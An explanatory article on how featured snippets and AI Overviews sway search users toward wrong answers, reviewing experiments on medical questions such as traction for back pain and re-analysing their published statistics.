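# How Featured Snippets and AI Overviews Lead Search Users to Adopt Wrong Answers

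## What are featured snippets and AI Overviews, and what does it mean to adopt their answers?

For years, a search results page was mostly a list of links, and readers decided which to open and which to believe. Google and other search engines now often place a single answer above the list. A featured snippet is a boxed passage that the search engine copies from one web page. An AI Overview is a summary that Google's language model (a program trained to produce text) writes from several pages. Both are prominent answers, a term for any single answer placed above the links.

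Researchers study prominent answers because people tend to believe them. In experiments, many participants finish a search believing the top answer, and when that answer is wrong, they do worse than people who saw only links.

*Google the Gatekeeper*, by Gleason, Hu and colleagues, traces Google's move from links to answers. Google started with ten blue links in 1998, then added the Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things, in 2012, featured snippets in 2014 and generative AI, as an opt-in trial, in 2023. In *Generative AI in Search*, Google's head of Search, Reid (2024), announced the wider launch of AI Overviews on 14 May 2024, starting with the United States. By May 2025 the feature had reached 200 countries, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Google also runs a separate chat-like product, AI Mode, in its own tab.

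### One query, three results pages

The example query here is "Does traction help low back pain?" Traction is a treatment in which a therapist or machine pulls on the spine. The three pages below are invented, but they follow the real layouts.

On the first page the reader sees only ordinary results, each with a web address, a blue title and a line or two from the page. One leads to a clinic that offers traction, another to a summary of clinical trials, and a third to a shop that sells stretching tables. Some extracts suggest the answer is yes and others suggest it is no, so the reader can see that the sources disagree and has to work out which to trust.

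The second page has a featured snippet on top. Google reverses the usual order in a snippet, putting the passage above the address and title, and draws a border around all three. The passage might be a sentence from the shop about relieving pressure on the discs, or one from the trial summary about traction making little difference. The other results still appear below the box and conflict as before.

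The third page opens with an AI Overview, which is a few sentences or bullet points with small links to web pages. It might read, "Traction gives some people short-term relief, but research does not support it for most back pain." Readers often have to press "Show more" to see the full text. Some overviews now expand automatically and push the ordinary results further down the screen, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries*.

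### How Google makes a featured snippet

To create a featured snippet, Google's software finds a page with a short passage that answers the query and quotes the passage in a box. Website owners cannot nominate a page, according to Google's *Featured snippets and your website*. Clicking the box takes the reader to the quoted passage on the original page. Google doesn't write a new answer, so a false statement in the box normally comes from the website. The box can still mislead when the website is right, because the passage may not fit the question.

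Google has described such a case in its own introduction to featured snippets. People who searched for how the Romans told time at night got a snippet about sundials, which don't work in the dark. The source page explained that the Romans used water clocks at night, but the software had matched the query to the more common question of how Romans told time and copied the wrong part. Readers who stopped at the snippet missed the right answer.

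Disagreement between pages is harder to notice. In the same post, Google admitted that "are reptiles good pets" and "are reptiles bad pets" produced contradictory snippets. Its systems sometimes favoured the page whose argument best matched the wording of the question, so each searcher got an answer that agreed with their phrasing. Google was then exploring fixes, including showing several snippets at once. Someone who searches for the benefits of traction could run into the same problem and would not know that a differently worded query brings up the opposite answer.

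Google has a rule that featured snippets on medical and other public-interest topics must not contradict well-established or expert consensus. It relies partly on users' reports to find snippets that break the rule.

### How Google makes an AI Overview

An AI Overview takes more steps to produce. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's most recent account of these steps, from November 2026. The system first runs an ordinary search, checks that the ranked results are relevant, and passes extracts from those pages to the model. The model may then run further searches, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a person asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the extra searches might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". For a question about traction, they might cover sciatica, side effects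 or home devices.

The model then writes its answer from the search results, and the system links to pages that support it. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. A plain chatbot can answer from patterns it learned in training without looking anything up. Google argues that grounding makes fabricated answers rare. Google's *AI Overviews*, a post from the month of the launch, attributes most errors to misread queries, misread nuances of language on a web page, or a shortage of good pages on the subject. Google also warns on its help page that overviews ["can and will make mistakes"](#).

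That page, Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, also advises readers to check anything important in more than one place.

An overview can report that sources disagree, but a featured snippet can do so only if its one source does. When the model leaves a disagreement out, the reader has little sign of it. The text combines sources without visible breaks, so readers have to open the links to find out which page supports which sentence and whether any pages conflict. Readers also don't see the extra searches, and they see only a selection of links, which Google's systems choose by weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout.

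Some of those links lead to sites that are not in the list below. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Haofei Xu, Umar Iqbal and Jacob Montgomery ran 55,393 trending queries and found that 29.8% of the websites cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. They conclude that Google picks sources for overviews differently from how it ranks links. Query fan-out would produce at least some of that gap, since the extra searches bring in extra pages.

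Both features can also appear on the same page. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that, for queries about pregnancy and baby care, the two gave inconsistent information in 33% of the cases where they appeared together, an inconsistency that readers will not notice if they stop after the first box.

### Adoption, overreliance and anchoring

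Adoption means ending a search with the view given by the prominent answer. The answer may be right or wrong, and the reader may have thought hard about it or not at all. Uncritical adoption is the narrower case of accepting the answer without checking or weighing it. Overreliance means following a system's output when it is wrong.

Suppose the box above the results for the traction query wrongly answers yes. Anna reads it, opens four links, compares them and still decides that traction helps. She has adopted the answer and overrelied on it, but not uncritically. Ben gets a box with the correct answer, no, and closes the tab at once. He has adopted the answer uncritically but not overrelied on it, and this did him no harm this time because the answer was correct.

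Anchoring, the pull of a first piece of information on later judgements, is a possible cause of adoption. Psychologists first demonstrated it with guesses at numbers. *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements* (Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler, 2022) uses the term for judging the credibility of search results by one's impression of the first result. Anchoring can also affect a judgement without leading to adoption. Chloe, who began certain that traction is useless, might see the box's wrong answer and still answer no, but with less certainty. Even then, anchoring may not be the cause, because she may have found the passage persuasive. To separate the two, a researcher would have to show the same passage in a different position.

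Most experiments record what people believe but not how they came to believe it. They can measure adoption and overreliance fairly directly, but researchers usually have to infer uncritical adoption.

### The standard experiment

The study by Bink and colleagues is a good example of how researchers test this. The team needed questions with known answers that most people don't know, so they first tried ten medical questions on 28 people. On the question about traction, seven people said yes, four said no and 17 were unsure. The team kept that question and three others with a similar spread of answers: whether antioxidants help female subfertility, whether sealants prevent tooth decay, and whether melatonin helps with jet lag.

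They then recruited 96 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website where researchers pay volunteers to take part in studies. Before each search, participants answered the question and rated their confidence in their answer. Without this step, people who already agreed with the prominent answer would look as if it had persuaded them.

Participants then saw a results page that the researchers had built. One version had ten ordinary results. The other three each had nine ordinary results and a featured snippet, which gave the correct answer in one version, an incorrect answer in another, and whichever answer contradicted the participant's own in the third. The researchers mixed correct and incorrect results and shuffled their order. To keep the snippets comparable, they had four judges rate how useful candidate passages were in answering the question, then used the highest-rated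 correct passage and the highest-rated incorrect one.

Participants rated the credibility of every result on the page, then answered the original question and rated their confidence again. Everyone saw all four versions, each with a different question, and the researchers rotated the pairings so that an easy question would not always appear with the same version. In other experiments, each person sees only one randomly chosen version.

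Participants could not click through to the websites. This isolated the effect of the results page, but people searching at home can open a source if they doubt the answer. They also have their own questions and more reason than paid volunteers to care about the answers.

### Why so many of the questions are medical

To call an answer wrong, researchers need an authority to check it against. In medicine they can use Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews. Cochrane reviewers search for all the trials of a treatment by a stated method, judge the quality of the trials and draw a conclusion from them together. Bink and colleagues labelled web pages as correct or incorrect according to whether the pages agreed with the Cochrane review. Health is also a suitable topic because many people look it up online, where there is both good and bad advice.

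Yes-or-no answers lose some detail. Traction was labelled "unhelpful", and the Cochrane review *Traction for low-back pain with or without sciatica* (Wegner, Widyahening and colleagues, 2013) supports that label, having found effects too small to matter clinically. But many clinicians still maintain that traction works, according to *Assessment of variability in traction interventions for patients with low back pain* (Alrwaily, Almutiri and Schneider, 2018). *Vertical traction for lumbar radiculopathy* (Vanti, Turone and colleagues, 2021) mentions a suggestion that some patients with a compressed nerve root may benefit, though the evidence on such patients is of low quality. A participant who thinks traction works for a few people has a defensible view but can't express it well with a yes or no.

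How much this matters depends on the claim. If a Cochrane label turned out to be mistaken, the experiment would still show how much a snippet sways people, but not that it led them away from the truth.

### Reading the numbers

To illustrate the statistics with invented figures, suppose 100 people see a page of ordinary results and another 100 see the same page with a wrong featured snippet on top. Before seeing the page, 65 people in each group know the right answer. Afterwards, 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second give the right answer.

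The page without a snippet is the control condition. Five fewer people answered correctly after seeing it, perhaps because the conflicting results unsettled them. The snippet group lost 35 correct answers, but about five of those losses would probably have happened anyway, so the snippet accounts for roughly 30.

Post-search accuracy, the share of people who answer correctly after seeing the page, is 60% in the control group and 30% in the snippet group. This is a drop of 30 percentage points, or a 50% reduction. Papers do not always distinguish between the two measures. Bink and colleagues report a "30.2% decrease" with incorrect snippets, but accuracy fell from 62.5% to 32.3%, which is a drop of 30.2 percentage points, or a reduction of nearly half.

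Some studies report an odds ratio instead. Odds are the number of people who answered correctly divided by the number who answered incorrectly. They are 60 to 40, or 1.5, in the control group and 30 to 70, or about 0.43, in the snippet group. Dividing the snippet group's odds by the control group's gives an odds ratio of about 0.29. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and anything below 1 means lower odds of a correct answer with the snippet. The snippet group gave half as many correct answers as the control group, but 0.29 is easy to misread as "29% as many". When outcomes are this common, an odds ratio makes an effect look larger than the percentages do.

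## What happens to people's answers when the featured snippet is wrong?

In the main experiment on this question, the share of people who answered correctly fell by about half after they saw a wrong featured snippet. In an older experiment without snippets, researchers filled the ordinary results with errors. It gives a sense of how much ordinary results alone can change people's answers.

### Errors in the ordinary results

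In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (2017), Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues asked 60 students about ten medical treatments, such as cinnamon for diabetes and insoles for back pain. According to Cochrane reviews, five of the treatments work and five do not. The students answered for two treatments without any search results. For each of the other eight, they saw a page of ten ordinary results, which they could open and read. Each page had either eight wrong results or eight right ones.

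People's answers were correct 43% of the time when they saw no search results, 65% when the results were mostly correct, and 23% when the results were mostly incorrect. People did worse with mostly incorrect results than with none, even though every misleading page included two correct results, one of them always in the top three.

These percentages look low partly because participants had three options: the treatment helps, it does not help, or the evidence is inconclusive. The study labeled every treatment as either helpful or unhelpful, so "inconclusive" always counted as wrong, which is harsh on people who might have gone on looking. The team also separately counted answers that were the opposite of the truth, which it called harmful. These made up 20% of answers when participants saw no search results, and 35% to 41% when they saw mostly incorrect results, depending on the order of the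 list.

The order of the results is the part of the study closest to a featured snippet. On half of the pages the top result was correct, and on the other half the first correct result came third. When the list was mostly correct, accuracy was 70% with a correct result on top and 59% with two wrong ones there. If order had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six (p = 0.16). When the list was mostly incorrect, with eight wrong results, accuracy was 23% in either order.

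Incorrect search results misled students much more about some treatments than others. Half of the students who answered the cinnamon question without results got it right, but none of the 24 who saw mostly incorrect results did. On caffeine for asthma, accuracy rose from 8% without results to 25% with mostly incorrect ones, perhaps because so few students knew the answer to begin with. Only 12 students answered each question without results, so the figures for single treatments are rough. Knowing about the treatment helped a little. Among students who saw mostly incorrect results, those who knew the treatment well were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. Even the well-informed group did no better than students who saw no results.

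Pogacar and colleagues did not ask participants what they believed beforehand because they worried that people who had committed to an answer would stick to it rather than admit to the experimenter that they had been wrong. Their study can therefore show that a misleading page lowers accuracy across a group, but not that any particular person changed their mind.

### One wrong box on an otherwise balanced page

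Bink and colleagues did ask beforehand, and they changed much less of the page. They put four questions to 96 participants, all drawn from the same ten that appear in the older study. Every page had five correct and five incorrect items, counting the snippet, so when the snippet was incorrect, five of the nine ordinary results were correct and four were incorrect.

The table gives the share of correct answers before and after people saw each type of page, and their average confidence on a scale from 1 to 7.

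| Results page | Correct before | Correct after | Change in points | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results only | 69.8% | 65.6% | −4.2 | 3.61 | 4.41 |
| Correct snippet | 60.4% | 75.0% | +14.6 | 3.54 | 4.89 |
| Incorrect snippet | 62.5% | 32.3% | −30.2 | 3.36 | 4.89 |
| Snippet contradicting the participant | 60.4% | 54.2% | −6.2 | 3.53 | 4.57 |

Accuracy fell by about 4 points even when the page had no snippet. If it would have fallen by the same amount on the other pages without their snippets, the incorrect snippet accounts for about 26 of the 30 points lost, and the correct snippet for a gain of about 19 points rather than 14.6.

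The average in the table understates how much the contradicting snippet changed people's answers. This snippet gave the wrong answer to people who had been right and the right answer to people who had been wrong. Many people in both groups changed their minds, and the changes mostly cancelled out.

Confidence rose on every type of page. People who had seen an incorrect snippet ended up with the same average confidence (4.89) as people who had seen a correct one, so participants could not have used how certain they felt to tell whether the snippet had misled them.

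The credibility ratings are harder to interpret because the study used only eight passages. Participants rated each result on an 11-point scale, and featured snippets averaged 7.8, compared with 6.49 for the top result on the page without a snippet. But incorrect snippets averaged 8.53, while correct ones averaged only 6.83, barely more than an ordinary top result. The team had picked the passages for usefulness, not for how convincing they were, so the incorrect ones may have been worded more firmly or come from more respectable-looking sites. With so few passages, the study can't separate the effect of the box from the effect of the text inside it.

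The snippet did not seem to change what people thought of the other results. Participants' credibility ratings matched the Cochrane labels about a third of the time on all four types of page, with or without a snippet. The ratings therefore show no sign that the snippet led participants to the wrong answer by making them more suspicious of the correct results below it.

### People who were unsure

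Participants who had been unsure of their first answer did worst. Bink and colleagues counted people as unsure if they rated their confidence below the midpoint of the scale. After an incorrect snippet, 80.4% of unsure people gave the wrong answer, compared with 34.0% after ordinary results alone. Among confident people, the two figures were much closer, at 43.8% and 38.7%. People who said they knew little about the topic were similar to the unsure group, with 75.0% giving the wrong answer after an incorrect snippet and 32.4% after ordinary results.

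About half of the unsure people, 49.0%, switched answers after seeing the incorrect snippet. The 80.4% also includes people who had given the wrong answer from the start and had no reason to change it.

Even among confident people, 42.9% changed their answer when the snippet contradicted it, compared with 16.1% of those who saw only ordinary results. Fewer of them changed their answer after seeing the incorrect snippet because some already had the answer it gave.

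### An error in the published statistics

The percentages above are consistent with one another, but several of the paper's significance tests cannot be right. The recalculation below is ours and does not appear in the paper.

To test whether accuracy changed, Bink and colleagues used McNemar's test, which is designed for cases where the same people answer a yes-or-no question twice. The test ignores everyone who kept the same answer. It compares the number who moved from right to wrong with the number who moved from wrong to right, since the two should be about equal if the page had no effect. Calling these numbers *b* and *c*, the statistic is

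(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Many programs first subtract 1 from the difference between *b* and *c* to correct for small samples. With or without this correction, a result above 3.84 is statistically significant by the usual standard, because chance alone would produce a result that high only one time in twenty.

With 96 people, the value can be at most 96, and only if every person switches in the same direction. The paper gives 225.73 for the incorrect snippet.

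The likely explanation is that the analysis counted each person ten times. Participants rated ten results on every page, so a data file with one row per rating would repeat each person's before and after answers on ten rows. The paper's comparison of how long people spent on each type of page also suggests this. Its degrees of freedom (a figure that depends on the number of observations) imply 3,840 observations, which is 96 people times four pages times ten ratings. There should have been 384, since each person had only one viewing time per page.

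If everyone was counted ten times, the real counts can be worked out from the published statistic. With the incorrect snippet, 60 of the 96 people were right beforehand and 31 afterwards, so 29 more people switched to the wrong answer than to the right one. Counting everyone ten times turns this difference into 290, and the correction lowers it to 289. Squaring 289 and dividing the result, 83,521, by the published 225.73 gives 370 switches. The true number would therefore be 37, with 33 people moving to the wrong answer and 4 to the right one.

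The same steps give whole numbers of people for the other three pages, which would be unlikely if the explanation were wrong. The paper's effect sizes depend only on the share of switchers who went in each direction, so counting each switcher ten times would not change them. The rebuilt counts reproduce all four published effect sizes.

| Results page | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Published statistic | Recalculated, with and without the correction |
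|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results only | 14 | 10 | 6.34 | 0.4 and 0.7 |
| Correct snippet | 10 | 24 | 56.83 | 5.0 and 5.8 |
| Incorrect snippet | 33 | 4 | 225.73 | 21.2 and 22.7 |
| Snippet contradicting the participant | 29 | 23 | 6.69 | 0.5 and 0.7 |

The main result is still highly significant, since a statistic near 22 would arise by chance only a few times in a million. The gain from correct snippets is also still significant, but the evidence for it is much weaker, with a p-value of about 0.02 or 0.03 rather than the paper's value of below 0.001. The small declines in accuracy with ordinary results and with contradicting snippets are no longer significant, so the experiment gives no good reason to think that a balanced page of ordinary results makes people less accurate.

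McNemar's test also treats each type of page separately, but comparing pages with and without a snippet is more useful. A rough calculation that treats answers on different pages as independent gives an extra loss of 26 points from the incorrect snippet (95% confidence interval about 11 to 41) and an extra gain of 19 points from the correct one (about 3 to 34). The data from 96 people show that a wrong snippet does substantial damage, but the estimate of how much is imprecise.

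Some of the paper's other tests have the same problem. The published statistics for the rise in confidence go up to 247,660, but 96 people can produce at most 4,656. The rises are large compared with the spread of the ratings, and would almost certainly still be significant with the right number of people. The finding that unsure people changed their answers more often than confident people also holds up, but the equivalent finding for people unfamiliar with the topic does not, because correcting the error reduces its statistic from 21.52 to about 2. The error does not affect the comparison between the credibility of snippets and ordinary top results, which used one figure per person.

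### Are wrong snippets more persuasive than right ones?

Accuracy fell twice as far with incorrect snippets as it rose with correct ones, and Bink and colleagues describe the harmful effect as the larger. The reconstructed counts suggest a more ordinary explanation than that people find false answers more convincing.

Of the 60 people who were right before they saw an incorrect snippet, 33 (55%) switched to the wrong answer. Of the 38 who were wrong before they saw a correct snippet, 24 (63%) switched to the right one. On the page where everyone saw a snippet that contradicted their answer, 50% of those who had been right and 61% of those who had been wrong switched. Among people who saw only ordinary results, 21% of those who had been right and 34% of those who had been wrong changed their answers.

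When a snippet contradicted people's initial answers, at least half of them changed their minds, whether the snippet was correct or incorrect. Correct snippets were, if anything, slightly more persuasive. Incorrect snippets misled more people than correct ones helped, mostly because more people started with the right answer. The reverse could be true for a question that most people get wrong at first.

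### Would clicking through have helped?

Participants in the snippet experiment could not open results, but people often do when they can. Wu, Sanderson and colleagues (2020), in *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results*, tracked the eye movements of 30 people as they looked for answers to 20 general questions. Some saw only ordinary results, and others also saw an answer box with either a useful passage or one that was on topic but did not answer the question. People finished without clicking in fewer than 2% of searches without a box, about 14% with a useful box and 5% with a useless one. Even with a box, participants opened at least one page in most searches, though people in a laboratory with nothing else to do may click more than usual. The useless passages were not false, so the study did not test whether opening a page corrects a wrong belief.

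The older experiment on ordinary results gives some reason for doubt. Its participants clicked an average of 3.5 times per question, yet accuracy still fell to 23% when most of the results were wrong. People who answered correctly had clicked somewhat more often than people who gave the opposite of the right answer (3.73 times versus 3.02). Reading more may have helped them, or careful people may both click more and answer better.

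A live search engine does not solve the problem either. Setayesh Ghajar (2023), in *Evaluating the Ability of Commercial Search Engines to Help People*, had 60 participants judge 12 treatments. They could run their own live searches on Google or Bing for eight of the treatments and had no search engine for the other four. With "inconclusive" again counted as wrong, accuracy on treatments that work was 49% without a search engine and 85% with one, while accuracy on treatments that do not work was 29% without and 33% with. When participants then had to choose between yes and no, accuracy on the treatments that do not work was lower with a search engine (62%) than without (68%).

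The experiment tested whole search engines rather than featured snippets, so it does not measure the added effect of a wrong snippet. It does show that people can search freely, open any result they like and still misjudge a treatment that doesn't work. Setayesh Ghajar also describes a 2020 study by Ghenai and colleagues that repeated the older experiment while participants said their thoughts aloud. Participants answered correctly 67% of the time when the results were mostly correct and 32% of the time when they were mostly incorrect, even though they were paying close attention.

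### How typical was the page?

Real results pages are seldom split evenly between right and wrong answers. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024) found that about 10% to 15% of the answers search engines returned to yes-or-no health questions were incorrect. At that rate, a wrong snippet would usually sit above results that mostly contradict it. It would probably mislead fewer readers there than on an evenly split page, where the other results don't favor either answer and the snippet can decide which one the reader accepts.

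When a snippet wrongly recommends a treatment that doesn't work, though, most of the other search results may agree with it. Pogacar and colleagues cite earlier work by White and Hassan in which about 81% of a major search engine's top ten results for queries about medical treatments reported that the treatment helps, and only 7% that it does not. The snippet experiment tested neither of these situations, so its 30-point drop applies only to pages whose results are evenly divided.

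The team deliberately picked unfamiliar questions, and people without a firm view followed the wrong snippet most often. The drop would probably be smaller for questions on which most people already have a confident opinion. But people tend to search for things they don't know, so testing unfamiliar questions is closer to ordinary searching than testing familiar ones.

One of the four labels is also open to dispute. The study treats antioxidants as unhelpful for female subfertility, which matches the 2013 version of the Cochrane review. That version's lead author said there was no evidence of benefit, according to *Study antioxidants do not improve a woman's chances of conceiving* in the trade publication Nutrition Insight. By 2020 the review had changed. Cochrane's *Vitamins and minerals for subfertility in women* covers 63 trials and concludes that antioxidants may help, though the evidence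 is of low or very low quality. It estimates that 20 in 100 women would have a baby without antioxidants and between 24 and 36 in 100 with them, but describes the difference as uncertain. A participant who trusted the supposedly wrong snippet might therefore have ended up closer to the newer review than one who didn't.

The paper does not report accuracy by question, so the effect of removing this one can only be estimated. If its results were similar to the others, removing it would leave about 25 people who moved to the wrong answer and 3 who moved to the right one, which is still far more lopsided than chance would produce. The label for melatonin is better supported. *Melatonin for the prevention and treatment of jet lag* (Herxheimer and Petrie, 2002) recommends it for adults who fly across five or more time zones.

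The low stakes for paid volunteers may have made the effect larger than it would be at home. But participants had to rate the credibility of all ten results before they answered, so they paid more attention to the rest of the page than many searchers would. They had also just committed to an answer, which the older study's designers feared would make people reluctant to change it, but more than half of those who had been right changed their answer after reading an incorrect snippet.

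Four questions and eight passages are a narrow base for a general claim about featured snippets, but the finding has since had some support from research on AI Overviews. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) also found lower accuracy on health questions when the AI Overview gave the wrong answer.

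## Does a wrong AI Overview have the same effect?

In the closest test so far, a wrong AI Overview lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points, similar to the drop from a wrong snippet. Markus Bink and David Elsweiler, who also worked on the snippet experiment, published the trial with Marten Risius and Udo Kruschwitz as *Can You Tell Me?*. They mainly wanted to test a chatbot that coached people in checking sources, so the trial leaves some questions about the overview unanswered.

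### A live search with a planted answer

The team recruited 261 people through Prolific and gave each person one of three questions from the snippet study: antioxidants for subfertility, melatonin for jet lag, or traction for back pain. Participants rated their familiarity with the topic and then searched. They could type any query and open any result. Afterwards they answered yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

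The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group saw only ordinary results, another saw an AI Overview above them, and the third had the overview plus the coaching chatbot. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the overviews from extracts of the search results, much as Google's own feature does. But when someone searched for a direct answer to the medical question, the model gave the wrong one, as the researchers had instructed.

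| Results page | People | Answered correctly | Opened at least one result | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results only | 88 | 65.9% | 85.2% | 5.33 |
| Wrong overview | 81 | 43.2% | 64.2% | 5.27 |
| Wrong overview and coaching chatbot | 92 | 52.2% | 42.4% | 5.08 |

The gap between the first two groups is 22.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 37. The effect on people who saw the false answer may be larger, because a query on a narrower point, such as side effects, may have produced an overview without it. The paper does not report how many people saw the false answer.

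In the overview group, 46 of the 81 people gave the wrong answer. About a third of the people who saw only ordinary results also got it wrong, so roughly 28 of those 46 would probably have been wrong anyway. The overview misled the other 18 or so, a little over one in five of the group.

The team takes the result as a sign that "users generally tend to uncritically adopt the viewpoint displayed". The data don't fully support this, because thirty-five people rejected the overview's answer and nearly two thirds of the group opened at least one result. The trial also did not measure how carefully anyone weighed the overview.

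People who had seen a wrong overview were about as confident as people who had not, and the small differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Similarly, wrong snippets left people no less confident than correct ones. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), by contrast, access to AI advice made people more confident, even though the advice was usually wrong. The comparison group may explain the difference, because everyone in the overview trial had search results to read, and in the snippet study ordinary results alone raised confidence.

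The advice experiments also let people answer "I don't know", and access to AI nearly eliminated that response. The overview trial required a yes or no, so it cannot show how many people would otherwise have stayed undecided. Some of its correct answers must have been guesses. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, which is higher than the overview group's score.

### Why the odds ratio is 0.26

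The paper reports an odds ratio of 0.26, but the raw counts show a milder effect. With ordinary results, 58 people were right and 30 wrong, so the odds of being right were 1.93. With the overview, 35 were right and 46 wrong, so the odds were 0.76. The odds ratio from these counts is 0.76 divided by 1.93, or 0.39.

The published figure comes from a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds while holding the others fixed, in this case the question and the person's familiarity with the topic. The model's ratio is lower mainly because the questions differed so much in difficulty. Pooling easy and hard questions moves the odds ratio towards 1, even if every group has the same mix of questions.

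The model's published coefficients can be turned back into percentages:

| Question | Predicted correct, ordinary results | Predicted correct, wrong overview | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antioxidants | 57% | 26% | 31 |
| Traction | 47% | 19% | 28 |
| Melatonin | 95% | 83% | 12 |

These are predictions, because the paper does not give actual accuracy for each question on each type of page. The model assumes that the overview cuts the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, to about a quarter of what they were. Predicted accuracy can therefore fall by 31 points on one question and 12 on another.

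The team counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0125. They had four hypotheses to test, and four tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 would have up to about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. Dividing the threshold by four, known as the Bonferroni correction, lowers that chance to about 5%. The overview's effect was significant at the stricter threshold, with a p-value below 0.001.

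The trial was preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. But all four hypotheses concerned the chatbot, and none predicted the effect of the overview alone. This matters less than it might, because the researchers planted the wrong answer to detect overreliance, and comparing the overview with ordinary results is the obvious way to do that.

### Most people ignored the wrong answer about melatonin

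Across all three groups, 89.4% of the 85 people asked about melatonin answered correctly, even though about two thirds of participants were given a page with a misleading overview. The share of correct answers was 41.7% for antioxidants and 32.6% for traction. Familiarity does not explain the difference, because people said they knew less about melatonin than about traction.

The rest of the page is a more likely reason. Of the three treatments, the study labels only melatonin as helpful, so its wrong overview said no, while the other two said yes. The ordinary results leaned towards yes. When the team had Gemini sort the extracts, about 40% gave only a yes and 19% gave only a no. People also preferred to open the positive results. Of the first clicks after each query, 93 went to results whose extracts said yes and three to results whose extracts said no.

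If that lean held for all three questions, the melatonin overview contradicted most of the results below it, while the antioxidant and traction overviews agreed with theirs. That would fit the expectation that a wrong answer misleads fewer people when the ordinary results disagree with it. But the paper averages the extracts over all the questions, and three questions are too few to rule out other explanations.

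*Blending Queries and Conversations* (Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler, 2025) gives some idea of what people conclude when nobody has planted a wrong answer. Its 22 participants answered the same three questions, plus the one about dental sealants, and could use live web search and a chatbot. The share of correct answers on melatonin rose from 55% before the search to 95% after it, but fell from 64% to 36% on antioxidants and from 59% to 14% on traction. Average confidence on traction rose from 2.09 to 5.50 out of 7. The low scores on antioxidants and traction in the overview trial therefore partly reflect what people find online, and the overview lowered them further.

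The disputed label for antioxidants is a problem here too, since nearly a third of the participants got that question.

### Did opening a result protect people?

Participants who opened at least one result answered correctly 62.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for those who opened none. The trial does not show that opening a result caused this 22-point difference. The researchers randomly assigned people to pages, but participants chose whether to click, and people who choose to click may be more careful to begin with.

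The groups also differed in how often they clicked. Of the 166 people who opened a result, 75 had no overview on their page, which alone made them more likely to be right. Even if clicking had no effect, this uneven mix of pages would produce a gap of about 4 points. The question people got could also matter. Nearly all the clicks went to results that said yes, which is the correct answer on melatonin but the wrong one on antioxidants and traction. If people with the melatonin question clicked more often, that would widen the gap.

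The overview seems to have discouraged clicking, since the share of people who opened any result was 21 points lower with it than without it. Yet the paper reports no significant difference in the number of results viewed, with averages of 2.00 for ordinary results, 1.88 for the overview and 1.62 for the chatbot. Those averages appear to leave out everyone who opened nothing, because multiplying each by the number of people in that group who clicked and adding the products gives 311, the number of clicks in the study. Averaged over all participants, the figures are about 1.7, 1.2 and 0.7.

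One reason the overview lowered accuracy could be that people clicked on fewer results. To test this, researchers would have to vary how much people click, for example by making some people open two results before they answer.

### Would a correct overview have helped?

The trial had no group with a correct overview, so the 23 points combine the effect of the wrong answer with any effect of having an overview at all, and the trial cannot separate the two. Any summary, even a correct one, might lower accuracy somewhat by discouraging people from reading further.

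This probably isn't the main explanation. In the snippet study, accuracy rose with a correct snippet and fell with an incorrect one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that when AI answers came without sources or explanations, people were right 67.2% of the time after a correct answer and 21.8% after an incorrect one. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot, and participants agreed with the incorrect answers more often than with the correct ones (78.2% against 67.2%). The incorrect answers sounded more plausible, much as the incorrect passages in the snippet study scored higher for credibility. A different set of questions might produce a smaller gap, and the participants were not looking at a search results page.

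There is less evidence on the effect of summaries that nobody has tampered with. Frommholz (2026), in *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, had 30 people use a social science search engine with and without AI summaries. They tended to find the version with summaries more useful and less work, and felt more confident in their decisions, but none of these differences was statistically significant. These ratings also can't show whether a summary misled someone, because people can be pleased with a summary that has misled them.

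A trial comparing correct overviews, incorrect overviews and a page of ordinary results would answer this question. It would also show whether correct overviews help as many people as incorrect ones harm, which we cannot tell from the 2026 trial.

### The coaching chatbot

The chatbot introduced itself as a Digital Literacy Copilot. It asked people how they would judge a source and taught them strategies such as lateral reading, which means leaving a page to find out what other sources say. It would not answer the medical question. People had to describe what they had found because the chatbot had no access to their queries, clicks or results.

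Of the 92 people who had access to the chatbot, 89 used it, and their conversations lasted about three minutes on average. Many wanted it to do something other than ask questions. One asked it, "Can you tell me?", which gave the paper its title, and another complained that "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Others liked the questions, and one wrote that "it made me think rather than just searching without thinking".

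The coached group scored 13.7 points lower than the group with ordinary results, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28 points lower to half a point higher. In the regression, the difference has a p-value of 0.043, which misses the corrected threshold of 0.0125 but would have passed the usual 0.05. These results don't support the paper's claim that accuracy with the chatbot "matched baseline levels". The paper also suggests that the coaching may have reduced the harm from the overview.

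A result that is not significant after a Bonferroni correction is poor evidence that there is no harm. The correction reduces false positives by requiring stronger evidence, which also makes real effects easier to miss.

It is also unclear whether the coaching helped. The coached group scored 9 points higher than the group with only the overview, but the team did not test this difference. A simple comparison gives a p-value of about 0.24 and a confidence interval from 6 points lower to 24 points higher. Adjusting for the question would lower the p-value, but by a rough estimate not below 0.05. The data are consistent with the chatbot removing anywhere from none to nearly all of the damage.

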